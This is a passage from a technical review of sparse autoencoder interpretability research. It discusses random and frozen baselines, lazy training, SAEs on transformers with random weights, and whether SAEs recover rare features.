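Only the soft-frozen SAE comes close to the trained one on reconstruction and editing, and it is the least random of the three. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction rotate by 37°, so up to 36% of its squared length can be new. With the same kind of random starting directions, explained variance was 0.43 when the decoder was fixed and 0.79 when it could rotate this far. This limited movement gave 84% of the improvement that full training gave.

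Korznikov and colleagues argue that such directions still can't match real features. In 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given feature lies within 37° of any of 73,728 random directions is practically zero. But a latent can contain part of a feature without matching it. Each soft-frozen direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any given feature, and its encoder trains without restriction. When the team tightened the limit to 0.95, which permits a rotation of only 18°, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Evidently, small rotations of many latents at once can produce much of the performance on these tests.

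The frozen decoder is a questionable baseline for probing and interpretability because both depend on when a latent is active, which the trainable encoder determines. The frozen encoder is a stricter control, and learning made a large difference to interpretability compared with it. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

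Training the encoder made a smaller difference in probing. Guessing also scores 0.5 there, and the frozen encoder achieved 61 to 80% of the trained SAEs' advantage over guessing, depending on the model, layer and SAE type. With tens of thousands of random latents to choose from, some will correlate with any given concept.

The editing scores have a different problem. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails at its target but leaves every other fact alone. On Llama, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance yet scored 0.485, while the trained SAE scored 0.527. At layer 19 of Gemma, all scores lay between 0.49 and 0.51, and their similarity mainly reflects how little the test measured.

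Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs beat the baselines by more than chance, using three runs of each. The difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. So trained SAEs usually beat the baselines, though often by little, and three runs are too few to conclude that the two are equal in the remaining comparisons. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method. The criticism is well supported for probing scores in particular, which mean little without a random baseline for comparison.

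### Have the recurring latents learned something?

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may train "lazily", reducing the error by slightly adjusting their random initial directions. After 5% of training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved.

We can check this idea against the results on seeds. Suppose two runs start from independent random directions, and each latent keeps a similarity of s with its own start. The starting directions are almost perpendicular, so any similarity between the final latents must come from what they learned, and it can be at most about 1 − s². For s = 0.8, that is 0.36, far below the threshold of 0.7. To reach the threshold, both latents must typically have rotated at least 57° from their starts, which corresponds to s below about 0.55.

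Lazy training therefore can't explain the 30% of latents that recurred in Llama, or the 87% in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents. These latents must have moved a long way towards something that both runs found in the activations. Lazy training might explain many of the latents that did not recur.

### Transformers that have learned nothing

Features found in both runs could still come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to transformers with random weights and found that automated interpretability scores did not distinguish them from trained ones. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

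Even in a transformer with random weights, each token has its own vector, which the residual stream carries forward through the layers. A latent that responds to the word "Paris" therefore correctly describes the activation, although the network has learned nothing about Paris. A language model that writes and tests descriptions of latents will easily describe this one and predict when it activates.

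The result doesn't mean that latents in trained networks are equally trivial. A latent for sarcasm and a latent for one word can get the same score, because the score doesn't measure how much computation a feature requires. But a high score alone can't show that training produced a feature. Bricken and colleagues' intervention on the Arabic-script feature is stronger evidence, because it changed the trained network's predictions in a specific way.

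### Common features and rare ones

The results on agreement and on random baselines are more compatible than they seem. Peng and colleagues found that common latents persist in larger dictionaries, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents are mostly rare and have little individual effect. In the planted test with unequal frequencies, SAEs recovered the common features and missed the rare ones. An SAE can therefore describe much of an average activation correctly even if most entries in its dictionary are wrong, and such an SAE will do better on tests that average over tokens than on tests that count latents.

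There is no fixed frequency below which features are too rare for an SAE to find. In the planted test, the three weaker SAEs would have missed features present in fewer than about 3% of activations, and TopK would have missed those in fewer than about 0.1%. The Arabic-script feature appears in 0.13% of tokens, yet the SAE of Bricken and colleagues found a latent for it. The limit presumably depends on the type of SAE, its size and the amount of training data. Someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour can therefore take little reassurance from the quality of the common latents. It would be safer to check whether the specific latent recurs in other runs and in larger dictionaries, and then to intervene on it.

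Even a common and persistent latent could reflect the training text, or a mixture that every SAE tends to learn. The two embedding models had 131,072 latents each, and about 11,000 pairs had activations with a correlation of at least 0.7, but this doesn't settle the question because both models were given the same texts. Repeating the persistence test on a transformer with random weights would be a useful control. If about 70% of the latents again recurred in every larger dictionary, persistence would be evidence about the text and the SAE, but not about what the network had learned.
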